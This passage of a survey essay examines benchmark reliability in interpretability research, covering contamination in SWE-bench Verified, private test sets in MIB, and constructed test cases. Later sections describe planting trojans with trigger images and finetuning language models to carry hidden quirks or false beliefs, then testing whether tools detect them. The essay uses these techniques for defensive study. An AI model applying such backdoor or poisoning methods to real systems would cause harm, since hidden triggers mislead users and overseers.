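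Unlike on ImageNet, some models' scores fell while those of other models of similar ability didn't. A harder test should have lowered all the scores. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. But the models with the largest drops could still solve many new problems, so memorisation explains only part of their scores.

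Selective reporting can distort a leaderboard even when every question is new. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask their own questions, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the result they preferred. They counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, picking the highest score would inflate the result by an average of about two standard deviations of the random error in a single score.

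Singh and colleagues also found that companies had very unequal access to the site's data. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test set rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and the site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. But the problem with choosing the best of many private attempts follows from simple statistics and doesn't depend on the disputed figures.

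### The life of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a language model can fix bugs that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. For each bug, the model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix. The fix passes if it satisfies two sets of hidden tests, one for the bug and one to check that everything else still works.

Some of the tests in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, rejected correct fixes, and some of the reports were too vague. OpenAI therefore hired software engineers to review 1,699 problems, with three people checking each one. It kept 500 and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, which quickly became a standard measure for new models.

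By early 2026, progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

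- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix. In one case, they required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% is a share of the problems OpenAI audited, which were the ones most likely to be faulty. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only three points above the best model.

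OpenAI also noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter in training from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on every problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

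Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but together they are worse than either alone. When a test accepts only one arbitrary version of the fix, a model that has seen that version has a large advantage over an equally good one that hasn't. Collecting new problems in the same way would remove the contamination for a while, but it would also introduce new faulty tests. In the terms used earlier, contamination raises *S* without raising *T*, while a faulty test separates *T* from *Q*.

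OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same. The audit doesn't establish how many points each model gained from contamination, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in which benchmarks people use. Still, OpenAI published examples that anyone can check, and they count against its own models too. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

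The recommended replacement, SWE-bench Pro, didn't last much longer. OpenAI reports that scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and has since audited it too. El Filali and Bedar (2026) observe in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that benchmarks once drove progress for years but now last only months.

### Which lessons apply to interpretability?

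The bound applies to any score that averages over independent test items, including probing accuracy. It doesn't directly cover SCR, which divides by an uncertain gap, or the unlearning score, which takes the best of 16 results.

Even for probing, the error bound depends on what counts as an item. SAEBench tests each of its 35 original probing tasks on 1,000 examples, for a total of 35,000. If those examples were independent, the bound for 100 methods fixed in advance would be about 0.011. But that bound applies only to new examples of the same 35 tasks. To learn whether an SAE isolates concepts in general, a researcher needs to treat the tasks or datasets as the items. The bound is then 0.19 with 113 tasks and 0.91 with five datasets, and the latter is too loose to be of almost any use.

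These limits are pessimistic because they allow for scores anywhere between 0 and 1. If one SAE's lead over another typically varied by 0.03 from dataset to dataset, the standard error of its average lead would be 0.013 with five datasets and 0.003 with 113. Five datasets are still too few to confirm the small differences that papers on SAE design often report. Several SAEBench metrics also use the same biographies and product reviews, which makes the problem worse.

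Similarity between methods probably helps SAE researchers, as it did researchers in image recognition. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs on the same tokens, so probes on those SAEs may well make many of the same mistakes, though nobody seems to have measured this. If the suite published results for each test example alongside the averages, researchers could measure the similarity and run the Ladder's item-by-item comparison.

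The results are less favourable for models that differ by small margins. The 26-point rise in ImageNet accuracy from AlexNet to PNASNet is easily large enough to survive a change of test set, but closely matched models changed places. PNASNet came first on the original test set with 82.9% and NASNet-A Large fourth with 82.5%, but on the new one NASNet-A Large came first and PNASNet third, both with 72.2%. Most new SAE designs differ from their rivals by margins closer to that 0.4-point gap than to the 26-point rise.

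The incentives also differ. Kaggle's participants knew that a fresh test set would decide the prizes, so they had good reason not to trust a lucky public score. SAE developers usually report the score they tuned on. The field is also small, so there are fewer attempts to overfit a suite but also fewer outsiders to check the results. Sometimes the same people designed both the benchmark and the methods that do well on it.

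Image benchmarks also had reliable labels, which interpretability lacks. Even if the SAEBench rankings stayed the same on new tasks, the scores could still reward the wrong property, much as SWE-bench's faulty tests did. For example, new SCR tasks built the same way would probably still rank a perfect SAE below some imperfect ones, as SCR did in Chanin's audit.

No one appears to have independently rebuilt SAEBench's test sets the way Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's. The sae-probes collection has many new tasks, but it isn't a replication because it also trains its probes differently. The biographies would be a good set to rebuild first, because De-Arteaga and colleagues documented how they extracted them from web crawls up to 2018, and anyone could apply the same rules to later crawls.

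Researchers could then score the SAEs released with SAEBench on both sets, plot the new scores against the old, and fit a line to show how much harder the new biographies are. If designs tuned on the suite after its release fell consistently below that line, that would be evidence of overfitting. If they fell on it, SAE researchers would have their first direct evidence that reusing these biographies has done little harm.

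## Would private test sets or changing tasks solve the problem?

Rebuilding an old test set measures overfitting after it has happened. Organisers can also try to prevent overfitting by keeping some test items secret or replacing them regularly. Interpretability already has a benchmark with secret items, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025).

### Two tracks, with public and private tests

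One track of MIB is for methods that find circuits, and the other is for methods that locate causal variables. Both use tasks with short answers that software can check:

- In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom left the office, Tom gave a pen to" and should continue with "Ann".
- In arithmetic, it adds or subtracts numbers of up to two digits.
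- In multiple-choice questions, it picks the letter for a colour that the prompt has already stated.
- ARC consists of school science questions, divided into an easy and a challenge set.

The causal variable track leaves out the ARC challenge questions and adds RAVEL. Each task has training data, validation data for tuning, and usually two test sets of equal size, one public and one private. Anyone can download the public set, which Mueller and colleagues intend for quick prototyping. For the private set, which they intend for ranking, users upload their results and the organisers' software scores them.

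A circuit is a set of components and connections that supposedly produces some behaviour. To test one, the software runs the model on a prompt but replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from an altered prompt. It then measures *m*, the strength of the model's preference for the right answer. If *N* is the whole model, *C_k* is a circuit containing at most a fraction *k* of its connections, and ∅ is an empty circuit, then the circuit's faithfulness is

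$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

MIB tests each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and computes two scores:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Circuits with a high CPR (circuit performance ratio) do the task well, and circuits with a CMD (circuit-model distance) near zero behave like the whole model. The two largest circuit sizes are 50% and 100%, so a method that recovered nothing until it had restored the entire model would still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, which is about what random circuits score.

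CPR has no upper limit, because a circuit can leave out components that work against the right answer. The best method's circuits for IOI in Gemma-2-2B score 3.20, so on average they favour the right answer about three times as strongly as the full model does. Such circuits may be useful for finding the components that help, but they describe the model's behaviour poorly, which is why MIB also reports CMD.

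A causal variable is an intermediate quantity in an algorithm that the model might be using, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Users submit a featurizer, an invertible function that rewrites activations in new coordinates, and identify the coordinates that hold the variable. To test a featurizer for the carry, the software might run the model on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and replace the values in the carry's coordinates with those from a run on 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the coordinates are right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. For most tasks, the score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

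### Neurons beat autoencoder latents

The best circuit-finding method overall was EAP-IG-inputs, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients at several points between the original prompt and the altered one. But MIB also includes a small model that its developers trained to contain a known IOI circuit. On that model, EAP-IG-inputs separated true connections from false ones with a score of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A cruder version of the method scored 0.78, even though its circuits imitated GPT-2 less closely on IOI, with a CMD of 0.29 against 0.03 for EAP-IG-inputs. One small model isn't enough to settle which method is better, but the method whose circuits imitate a model most closely may not be the best at finding its true circuit.

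For causal variables, the table shows accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers and types of altered prompt.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Answer letter | Answer position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 75 | 58 | 63 | 94 | 77 | 54 |
| Neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 | 86 | 66 | 47 |
| SAE latents | 64 | 50 | 55 | 80 | 58 | 38 |
| Principal components | 62 | 48 | 53 | 65 | 53 | 37 |
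| Whole activation | 53 | 47 | 47 | 77 | 46 | 35 |

The first three columns come from RAVEL, the next two from the multiple-choice questions and the last from addition. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions from examples of the variable. The next three methods start from ready-made units and use a trained mask to select which ones to swap. "Neurons" here means the individual numbers in an activation, with no featurizer.

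Neurons score higher than SAE latents on these averages in all 16 of MIB's comparisons, including those on Gemma-2-2B and the easy ARC questions. Some margins are only a point or two, and SAEs are sometimes slightly ahead at the best single layer. The test also puts SAEs at a disadvantage. To make an SAE invertible, the software adds back its reconstruction error from the original prompt, so any information about the variable that the SAE missed stays in place during the swap. Mueller and colleagues also didn't search exhaustively for the best settings. Still, the result agrees with earlier evidence that SAEs are seldom the best tool for a concept that somebody has already named.

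### How private are the private sets?

The IOI private set tests transfer, because its names and objects don't appear in the public data. The other private sets are weaker tests. The arithmetic prompts come from a complete list of number pairs and six published templates. ARC's original test sets, public since 2018, contain 2,376 easy and 1,172 challenge questions, exactly twice as many as MIB's public test sets. Anyone could therefore probably reconstruct the private half by removing the public questions. The private multiple-choice set has only 50 questions, so a method with a true accuracy of 90% could easily score from 82% to 98%.

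Mueller and colleagues give results on both sets for the circuit methods they tested. The table shows EAP-IG-inputs.

| Task and model | CPR, public | CPR, private | CMD, public | CMD, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 1.85 | 1.89 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Gemma-2-2B | 3.20 | 3.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 1.16 | 1.61 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
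| Multiple choice, Gemma-2-2B | 1.64 | 1.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The IOI scores hardly change, so circuits found with one set of names also work with new ones. The CPR on ARC Challenge falls by two-thirds, and the paper doesn't explain why. Three related methods fall just as far, to between 0.26 and 0.31, barely above the 0.25 that a useless circuit gets. Overfitting is an unlikely cause, because nobody had tuned these baselines on the public test set and their CMD hardly moved. CPR and CMD use different circuits, so one can change without the other, but a mistake in processing the private set seems at least as likely. A gap between public and private scores therefore needs investigating before anyone attributes it to overfitting.

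### The BlackboxNLP shared task

The organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a public competition on MIB in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams entered ten methods, eight for circuits and two for causal variables.

Two approaches to finding circuits did well. Mondorf and colleagues combined several methods, and their best version averaged three kinds of gradient-based scores with scores from a slower method that learns which connections to delete. It had the highest CPR on every combination of task and model they entered, but they entered only three. Nikankin and colleagues recalculated each connection's importance on different samples of the training data and removed connections that helped on some samples and hurt on others. This gave good CMD scores on most tasks, but a much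 worse 0.45 on multiple-choice questions with Llama, where the best baseline had 0.09. A third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths through the network. Their CPR for IOI was 2.24 in GPT-2 but only 0.35 in Qwen.

Arad and colleagues published no public-set scores for the entries, so readers can't calculate from their report how much any entry's score fell on the private set. They label all the circuit results as private, but the baseline figures are identical to those in MIB's main results, which appear to come from the public set. The combined method's lead is smaller against MIB's private scores. Its CPR for IOI in GPT-2 was 2.43, which is 0.13 above the best baseline in the shared task's table but only 0.04 above the best private score in the MIB paper. For Qwen, the lead shrinks from 0.25 to 0.15.

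How much a private set helps also depends on who has access to it. Arad and Belinkov helped organise the competition and also co-authored the entry by Nikankin and colleagues, and several of that team had worked on MIB. There is no sign that anyone misused the private data, and such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field. But outsiders would have more reason to trust the ranking if people who weren't competing held the private items.

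The largest gains were in the causal variable track. Hirlimann and colleagues extended DAS with non-linear functions, which raised accuracy on Llama from 75% to about 84% for continents, from 58% to 70% for countries and from 63% to 72% for languages. Gains on multiple-choice questions were between 0 and 4 points, and there was no gain on the carry variable. The organisers warn that a non-linear featurizer might find variables that the model doesn't contain.

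### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with a flexible enough featurizer, almost any network that solves a task will match almost any algorithm for it.

Suppose the algorithm for IOI first works out whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and then picks the answer. For every pair of prompts, the algorithm predicts what the network should answer after a swap. The featurizer has to rearrange the space of activations so that each swap lands on a point from which the rest of the network produces that answer. Several assumptions guarantee that it can:

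1. The possible prompts are countable, meaning that they could be listed one by one, as all finite strings of text can.
2. Different prompts always produce different activations, so the featurizer can tell every case apart.
3. At each layer, every answer has some activation that leads to it. Networks are continuous, so all points close enough to that activation lead to the same answer.

The swaps involve only a countable number of points, while each answer has an uncountable region of activations that produce it, so every swapped point can always be placed in the right region. The proof also assumes that the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps. The resulting featurizer works like an enormous lookup table. It makes every swap succeed, but a researcher learns nothing from it about how the network solves the task.

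This proves only that such a featurizer exists, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether ordinary training could find one. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and, as the featurizer, an invertible neural network of up to eight layers. The featurizer reached 100% accuracy on held-out test data for models with random weights, which can't do IOI at all. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the eight-layer featurizer had near-perfect accuracy throughout the model's training. Linear featurizers came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

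These featurizers passed a held-out test, so they had done more than memorise the training examples. But their accuracy was low when the researchers tested them on names that weren't used in training. They had apparently learned something about the training names that carried over to new sentences.

A random network would therefore also have scored perfectly on a private test set drawn in the same way as the public one. Such a set can expose methods that have overfitted particular test items, but it can't correct a score that rewards the wrong thing. MIB's private IOI set is a stricter test because it uses new names, and it might well have exposed these featurizers. This is untested, because nobody entered a causal variable method for IOI in the shared task.

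### Does the argument apply to the winning featurizers?

It may not. The organisers report that the non-linear method uses its extra network only during training, so the featurizer they scored may have been far less flexible than the invertible networks in the Pythia experiments. A simpler version, with one fixed non-linear function and no extra network, did equally well on RAVEL. The gains could therefore come from better training. But Arad and colleagues are right to ask for more checks, because we can't tell from the score alone whether the training was better or the featurizer is doing the task for the model.

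One way to limit the problem is to allow only linear featurizers. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this, reporting that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. But researchers who use only linear tools are unlikely to find such a case. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks do encode concepts non-linearly, and methods restricted to linear featurizers would miss those concepts.

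*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear featurizers can go wrong too, by linking unrelated features into an imitation of the variable the researcher expected. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement between a network and an algorithm doesn't establish where in the network each variable is.

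A more practical safeguard is to train every featurizer a second time on a copy of the model with random weights and report both scores. If a method gets 84% on the real model and 50% on the random one, most of its success probably depends on what the model has learned, whereas 84% on both would not be evidence about the model. MIB would need to change one rule, because it currently discards prompts that the model answers incorrectly, which would leave almost none for a random model.

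### Benchmarks that keep changing

Private items also lose their value over time, as teams learn from repeated submissions or the items leak. The alternative is to replace them.

LiveBench, which White, Dooley and colleagues released in 2024, tests language models on questions drawn from recent sources, such as mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. A model can't have seen a question in training if its training data ended before the source appeared. The questions have objective answers, so software can mark responses without a human or model judge. The organisers planned to replace the whole set about every six months, which means continually finding new material, writing questions and checking the answers.

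Dynabench, launched by Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues around 2020, collects new test items from people who try to write examples that fool a current model. When the model answers wrongly, other people check that the writer's own answer is correct. Developers then train a stronger model and start another round. This keeps the test from becoming too easy, but it is expensive, and each item costs more as models improve, because people need more attempts to fool them. The items are also chosen to be difficult for one particular model, so the test may be unfair to that model and closely related ones.

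In both cases, scores from different dates are hard to compare because the new questions may be harder. Organisers can rerun old models on the new questions, but companies often withdraw old models. This is less of a problem for interpretability researchers, who can keep copies of open models and SAEs indefinitely.

### A rotation for a probing suite

SAE researchers have another advantage. LiveBench needs recent questions because new language models train on recent text. An SAE suite can go on studying the same language model, whose training data will never change, so its organisers can collect several years of test data at once. A five-year plan could work like this:

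1. Collect 240 labelled datasets by one written procedure, covering many kinds of text and concept.
2. Draw 40 at random as a public core that stays the same for all five years. Divide the other 200 at random into five sealed parts of 40.
3. Each year, open one sealed part, score every team's SAE on it once, and then publish the data.
4. Score the same ten reference SAEs on the core and on every new part.

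The random division should keep the yearly parts about equally hard, and the reference SAEs correct for the differences that remain. Suppose the references average 0.80 in the first year, when the best new SAE gets 0.83, and 0.76 in the second, when another new SAE gets 0.80. The second SAE has a lower raw score but a larger lead over the references, 0.04 rather than 0.03. This correction assumes that harder datasets lower every SAE's score equally. They may not, since the gaps between image classifiers widened on the rebuilt test sets. The references should therefore range from poor to excellent, so that the organisers can measure whether the gaps between SAEs widen too.

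If leads vary by 0.03 between datasets, as assumed earlier, the standard error over 40 datasets is 0.005, so the growth from 0.03 to 0.04 could be due to chance. Comparing an SAE's lead on the core with its lead on that year's part could detect overfitting of about 0.013 or more. The core would be becoming less reliable as a test if many teams showed a gap in the same direction that grew each year, while the reference SAEs showed no gap.

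Labelling the data would cost far more than computing the scores. At the size of SAEBench's probing tasks, 240 datasets would need 1.2 million labelled examples. With 1,000 training examples and 500 test examples per dataset, they would need 360,000. Many labels could come free with the text, such as the programming language of a file or the category of a product. Scoring 30 entries and ten references on 80 datasets at the speed of sae-probes would take about seven hours a year on one graphics card, once the software had stored the language model's activations.

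Limiting each team to one scored entry a year would also prevent teams from submitting many versions and reporting the best. Feedback would be slow, though teams could still use the core and the published parts for development.

Probing can't detect a damaged decoder, so the yearly part also needs at least one test that edits the model, such as a version of RAVEL with new entities and attributes each year. Every entry to that test should include its score on a randomised model.

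## Can test cases be built so that only a correct explanation passes?

An evaluator can build a known mechanism or flaw into a network and check whether a method finds it. This gives her an answer key, which ordinary language models lack. She can also choose cases on which she knows a shortcut will fail. Both approaches are useful when a wrong explanation scores well on old and new test items alike, because adding fresh items doesn't help then.

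### Two networks with the same answers

Suppose two small networks each receive three bits, *a*, *b* and *c*, and output whether the number of ones is odd. Network 1 computes whether *a* and *b* differ, stores the result in a hidden unit, and compares it with *c*. Network 2 computes whether *b* and *c* differ, stores that, and compares it with *a*. They give the same output on all eight inputs.

A method that only changes inputs and records outputs must describe both networks the same way. The claim that the network compares *a* and *b* first would be right about Network 1 and wrong about Network 2. Barez and colleagues distinguish mechanistic interpretability from behavioural evaluation, which covers only what a model outputs, and no amount of behavioural evaluation could tell these two networks apart.

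Swapping an activation can distinguish the two networks. The evaluator runs each network on the input 000, but replaces the hidden unit's value with its value on 100. In Network 1, the unit changes from 0 to 1, and the output changes from "even" to "odd". In Network 2, nothing changes, because *b* and *c* are the same in both inputs.

The evaluator has to choose the swaps carefully. If she takes the hidden value from 010 instead, both networks switch to "odd", and the wrong explanation passes. If she draws swaps at random, the wrong explanation predicts the output correctly half the time. If she uses only swaps on which the two explanations disagree, the wrong explanation's predictions are always incorrect.

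She can also give credit only when a method describes both networks correctly. A method that ignores the hidden unit scores zero on the pair, instead of the 50% it would get if she marked each network separately. A third network that stores all eight answers in a table would catch methods that assume one of the two expected routes.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built something similar with real transformers. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-coded six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 variants of each. Their method estimates from activations alone whether two models use the same algorithm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between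 sorting and counting. All the models were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs were nearly the same, whereas the outputs in the example above were identical.

Networks can also learn different rules without anyone planting a difference. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 270 networks trained to recognise balanced brackets, which followed different rules on unfamiliar strings. Their internal structure on familiar strings helped predict which rule each would follow. In one version of the experiment, however, ablating that structure did not change the behaviour on unfamiliar strings. A method can therefore pass a prediction test by finding a reliable sign of the mechanism instead of the mechanism itself.

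Even a planted mechanism may not be the only explanation that fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and several algorithms passed the usual causal tests on the same network. An evaluator should therefore check whether an unexpected answer also fits before marking it wrong.

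### Programs turned into transformers

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs use RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The compiler works in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph of operations.
2. It lists the values that each operation could produce.
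3. It turns operations on single tokens into feed-forward blocks, and operations that move information between tokens into attention heads.
4. It assigns these blocks to layers so that each one runs after the blocks it depends on.
5. It gives each variable its own directions in activation space, which no other variable uses.
6. It writes out the weights.

One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". A feed-forward layer marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks. After "xacx", the output is 0.5. Anyone testing an interpretability method on this model knows where both steps happen.

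Compiled models are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and parts that the program doesn't need do nothing. A method could find many of their circuits just by listing the components with non-zero weights.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to make the models more realistic without losing the answer key. They trained new transformers to follow 85 Tracr programs and a simplified circuit for the name-completion task IOI, which makes 86 models in all. Training rewards three things:

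- The network gives the right answer on ordinary inputs.
- When the software swaps an activation inside the planned circuit, the output changes as it would in the program.
- When the software swaps an activation outside the circuit, the answer stays right.

The third requirement was new. For a component *V* outside the circuit, it adds the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; M_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

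Here *y_b* is the correct answer for input *b*, and the second term is the network's output on *b* when *V* is set to its activation on another input, *s*. Networks trained without this loss passed the tests on the planned circuit but did some of the computation outside it, so the planned circuit was not a correct answer key for them.

The software scores a circuit-finding method by varying how strictly the method selects connections and comparing its choices with the true circuit. The score is the chance that the method ranks a random true connection above a random false one. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the models. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components (*p* ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that researchers had found by hand, couldn't determine which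 of the two was better. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that many published hand-found circuits fail strict tests, which makes them a doubtful standard for judging methods.

ACDC may have won partly because of how Gupta and colleagues made the models. They noticed that the networks had very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until the swaps worked perfectly. This could have put subnetwork probing, which uses gradients, at a disadvantage it wouldn't have on an ordinary model. However, another gradient-based method still did about as well as ACDC.

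The evidence that InterpBench's models are realistic is mixed. Their weights are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks. ACDC's results on ordinary networks are also closer to its results on InterpBench's models than to its results on Tracr models, but ACDC is one of the methods being tested. Setting components outside the circuit to zero changed some outputs. InterpBench acknowledges that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

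Each InterpBench model performs a single small task, so it has too few features to be a useful test of sparse autoencoders. SynthSAEBench has many more features, but it generates activations artificially instead of taking them from a working model.

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, put known algorithms into GPT-2-large by training it to carry the compiled program's variables in part of its activation space while keeping its ordinary language ability. The model reached 99.9% accuracy on a bracket-matching task, 99.2% on counting letters and 95% on addition. Adding noise to the planted variables hurt performance much more than adding noise in random directions, so the model was using them.

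But the algorithm didn't always work on unfamiliar inputs. Bracket matching stayed above 96%, while counting fell to 2.8% on texts three times as long, and addition fell to 0.9% on four-digit numbers. The original programs couldn't handle some of these tests either. Still, Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model probably doesn't represent the same variables far from its training data. The answer key is therefore reliable only near the data used to plant the algorithm.

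### Hidden triggers in image classifiers

Planting a flaw in a model is often easier than planting a whole algorithm. A trojan is a planted association between a trigger and a wrong output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) put 12 trojans into an ImageNet classifier, four of each type in the table. They added triggers to a small fraction of the training images, or found images that already contained one, and changed those images' labels.

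| Trigger | Example | How often triggers of this type work |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley face makes any picture a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar-like texture makes any picture a "vizsla" | 82–100% |
| Natural object | A fork makes any picture a "cicada" | 31–43% |

A trojan is a good test because ordinary test images don't reveal it unless they happen to contain the trigger. Casper and colleagues nevertheless used images that already contained the trigger to test 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output. Most of the tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

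The researchers then tested nine tools that generate images to show what the classifier responds to. For each tool, 100 people looked at its images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people shown the best tool's images were right 49% of the time. No tool was generally successful on style trojans. The multiple-choice format also made the task easier than real debugging, where nobody supplies a list containing the right answer.

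A competition held for the 2024 SaTML conference on trustworthy machine learning removed that help. The same classifier contained four more trojans whose triggers the organisers had kept secret, and entrants could use any means to identify them. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report these guesses:

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
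|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Moore and colleagues | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

The carrot made the classifier answer "drum", and the potted plant made it answer "punching bag". Barrels look like drums, and boxing gloves are used with punching bags, so Nguyen's wrong guesses may reflect associations that any good classifier would learn.

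Both entries that found all four triggers could filter out such associations. Nicolson turned words into directions in the classifier's activation space and measured how strongly each direction pushed the classifier towards a given answer. He then ranked the words by how much more they affected the trojaned classifier than a clean one. Yun and colleagues trained an image generator to produce patches that fooled the trojaned classifier, and also used differences between that classifier's predictions and a clean model's.

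This was a legitimate way to win, but it limits what the result shows about real debugging. The trojans were the main difference between the two classifiers, and someone looking for an unknown flaw rarely has a copy of the model without it. The secret triggers tested whether the methods worked on new objects, but not on new kinds of trojan, because all four were natural objects that the same team had planted in the same network.

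A 2025 competition moved beyond image classifiers, asking entrants to reconstruct triggers hidden in 45 time-series forecasting models. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), the organisers told entrants the size of each trigger and roughly what it did.

### Planted behaviours can be too conspicuous

The main objection to constructed targets is that planting something may leave traces that ordinary training wouldn't. A method could then score well by detecting the traces.

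*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 language models that researchers had trained on narrow topics to give them unusual behaviours or false beliefs. It compared each model's activations with those of the original model on the first five tokens of unrelated web text. The average difference often revealed the training topic. One model had been trained on documents containing false facts about cakes. When the researchers added the average difference to its activations as it wrote, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about baking cakes.

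In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They used seven training methods to give two small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also trained "students", which learned the quirk from the outputs of these models.

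One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models but only 16.3% for the students. The students may be harder to interpret because they learned from a model's ordinary writing, while the directly trained models learned from data with an unnatural style. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

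There is no simple way to make the planted quirks more realistic. The 2025 study mostly removed the traces by mixing unrelated text into the training data. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. The training method that was easiest to detect also varied from quirk to quirk.

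These results are a strong reason not to trust a score from models whose unwanted behaviours were all planted the same way. They don't show that the planting method changes which tool is best, because the study measured its tools on different scales. The models had only about a billion parameters. Nobody knows which planting method comes closest to how unwanted behaviours arise in ordinary training.

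### What failure on an easy case shows

Defenders of constructed targets reply that an easy test is still useful when a method fails it. Gupta and colleagues argue that if a method can't find accurate circuits in InterpBench's tiny models, it won't give faithful results in large language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make much the same argument for SynthSAEBench.

The argument works if the planted case is easier in every respect that matters to the method. Most of the saliency tools, for example, did little or no better than an edge detector even when the trigger was in plain view in the image, so there is little reason to expect them to do better on a subtler flaw. InterpBench is a counterexample because its gradients are small, so a gradient-based method might fail there and still work on an ordinary model.

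Failure on the style trojans is also ambiguous, because the tools may have missed the triggers or produced accurate images that people couldn't match to a texture. In 2023, Casper and colleagues said it was unclear how strongly failure on their benchmark should count against a tool, even though they thought trojans might be much easier to find than real bugs.

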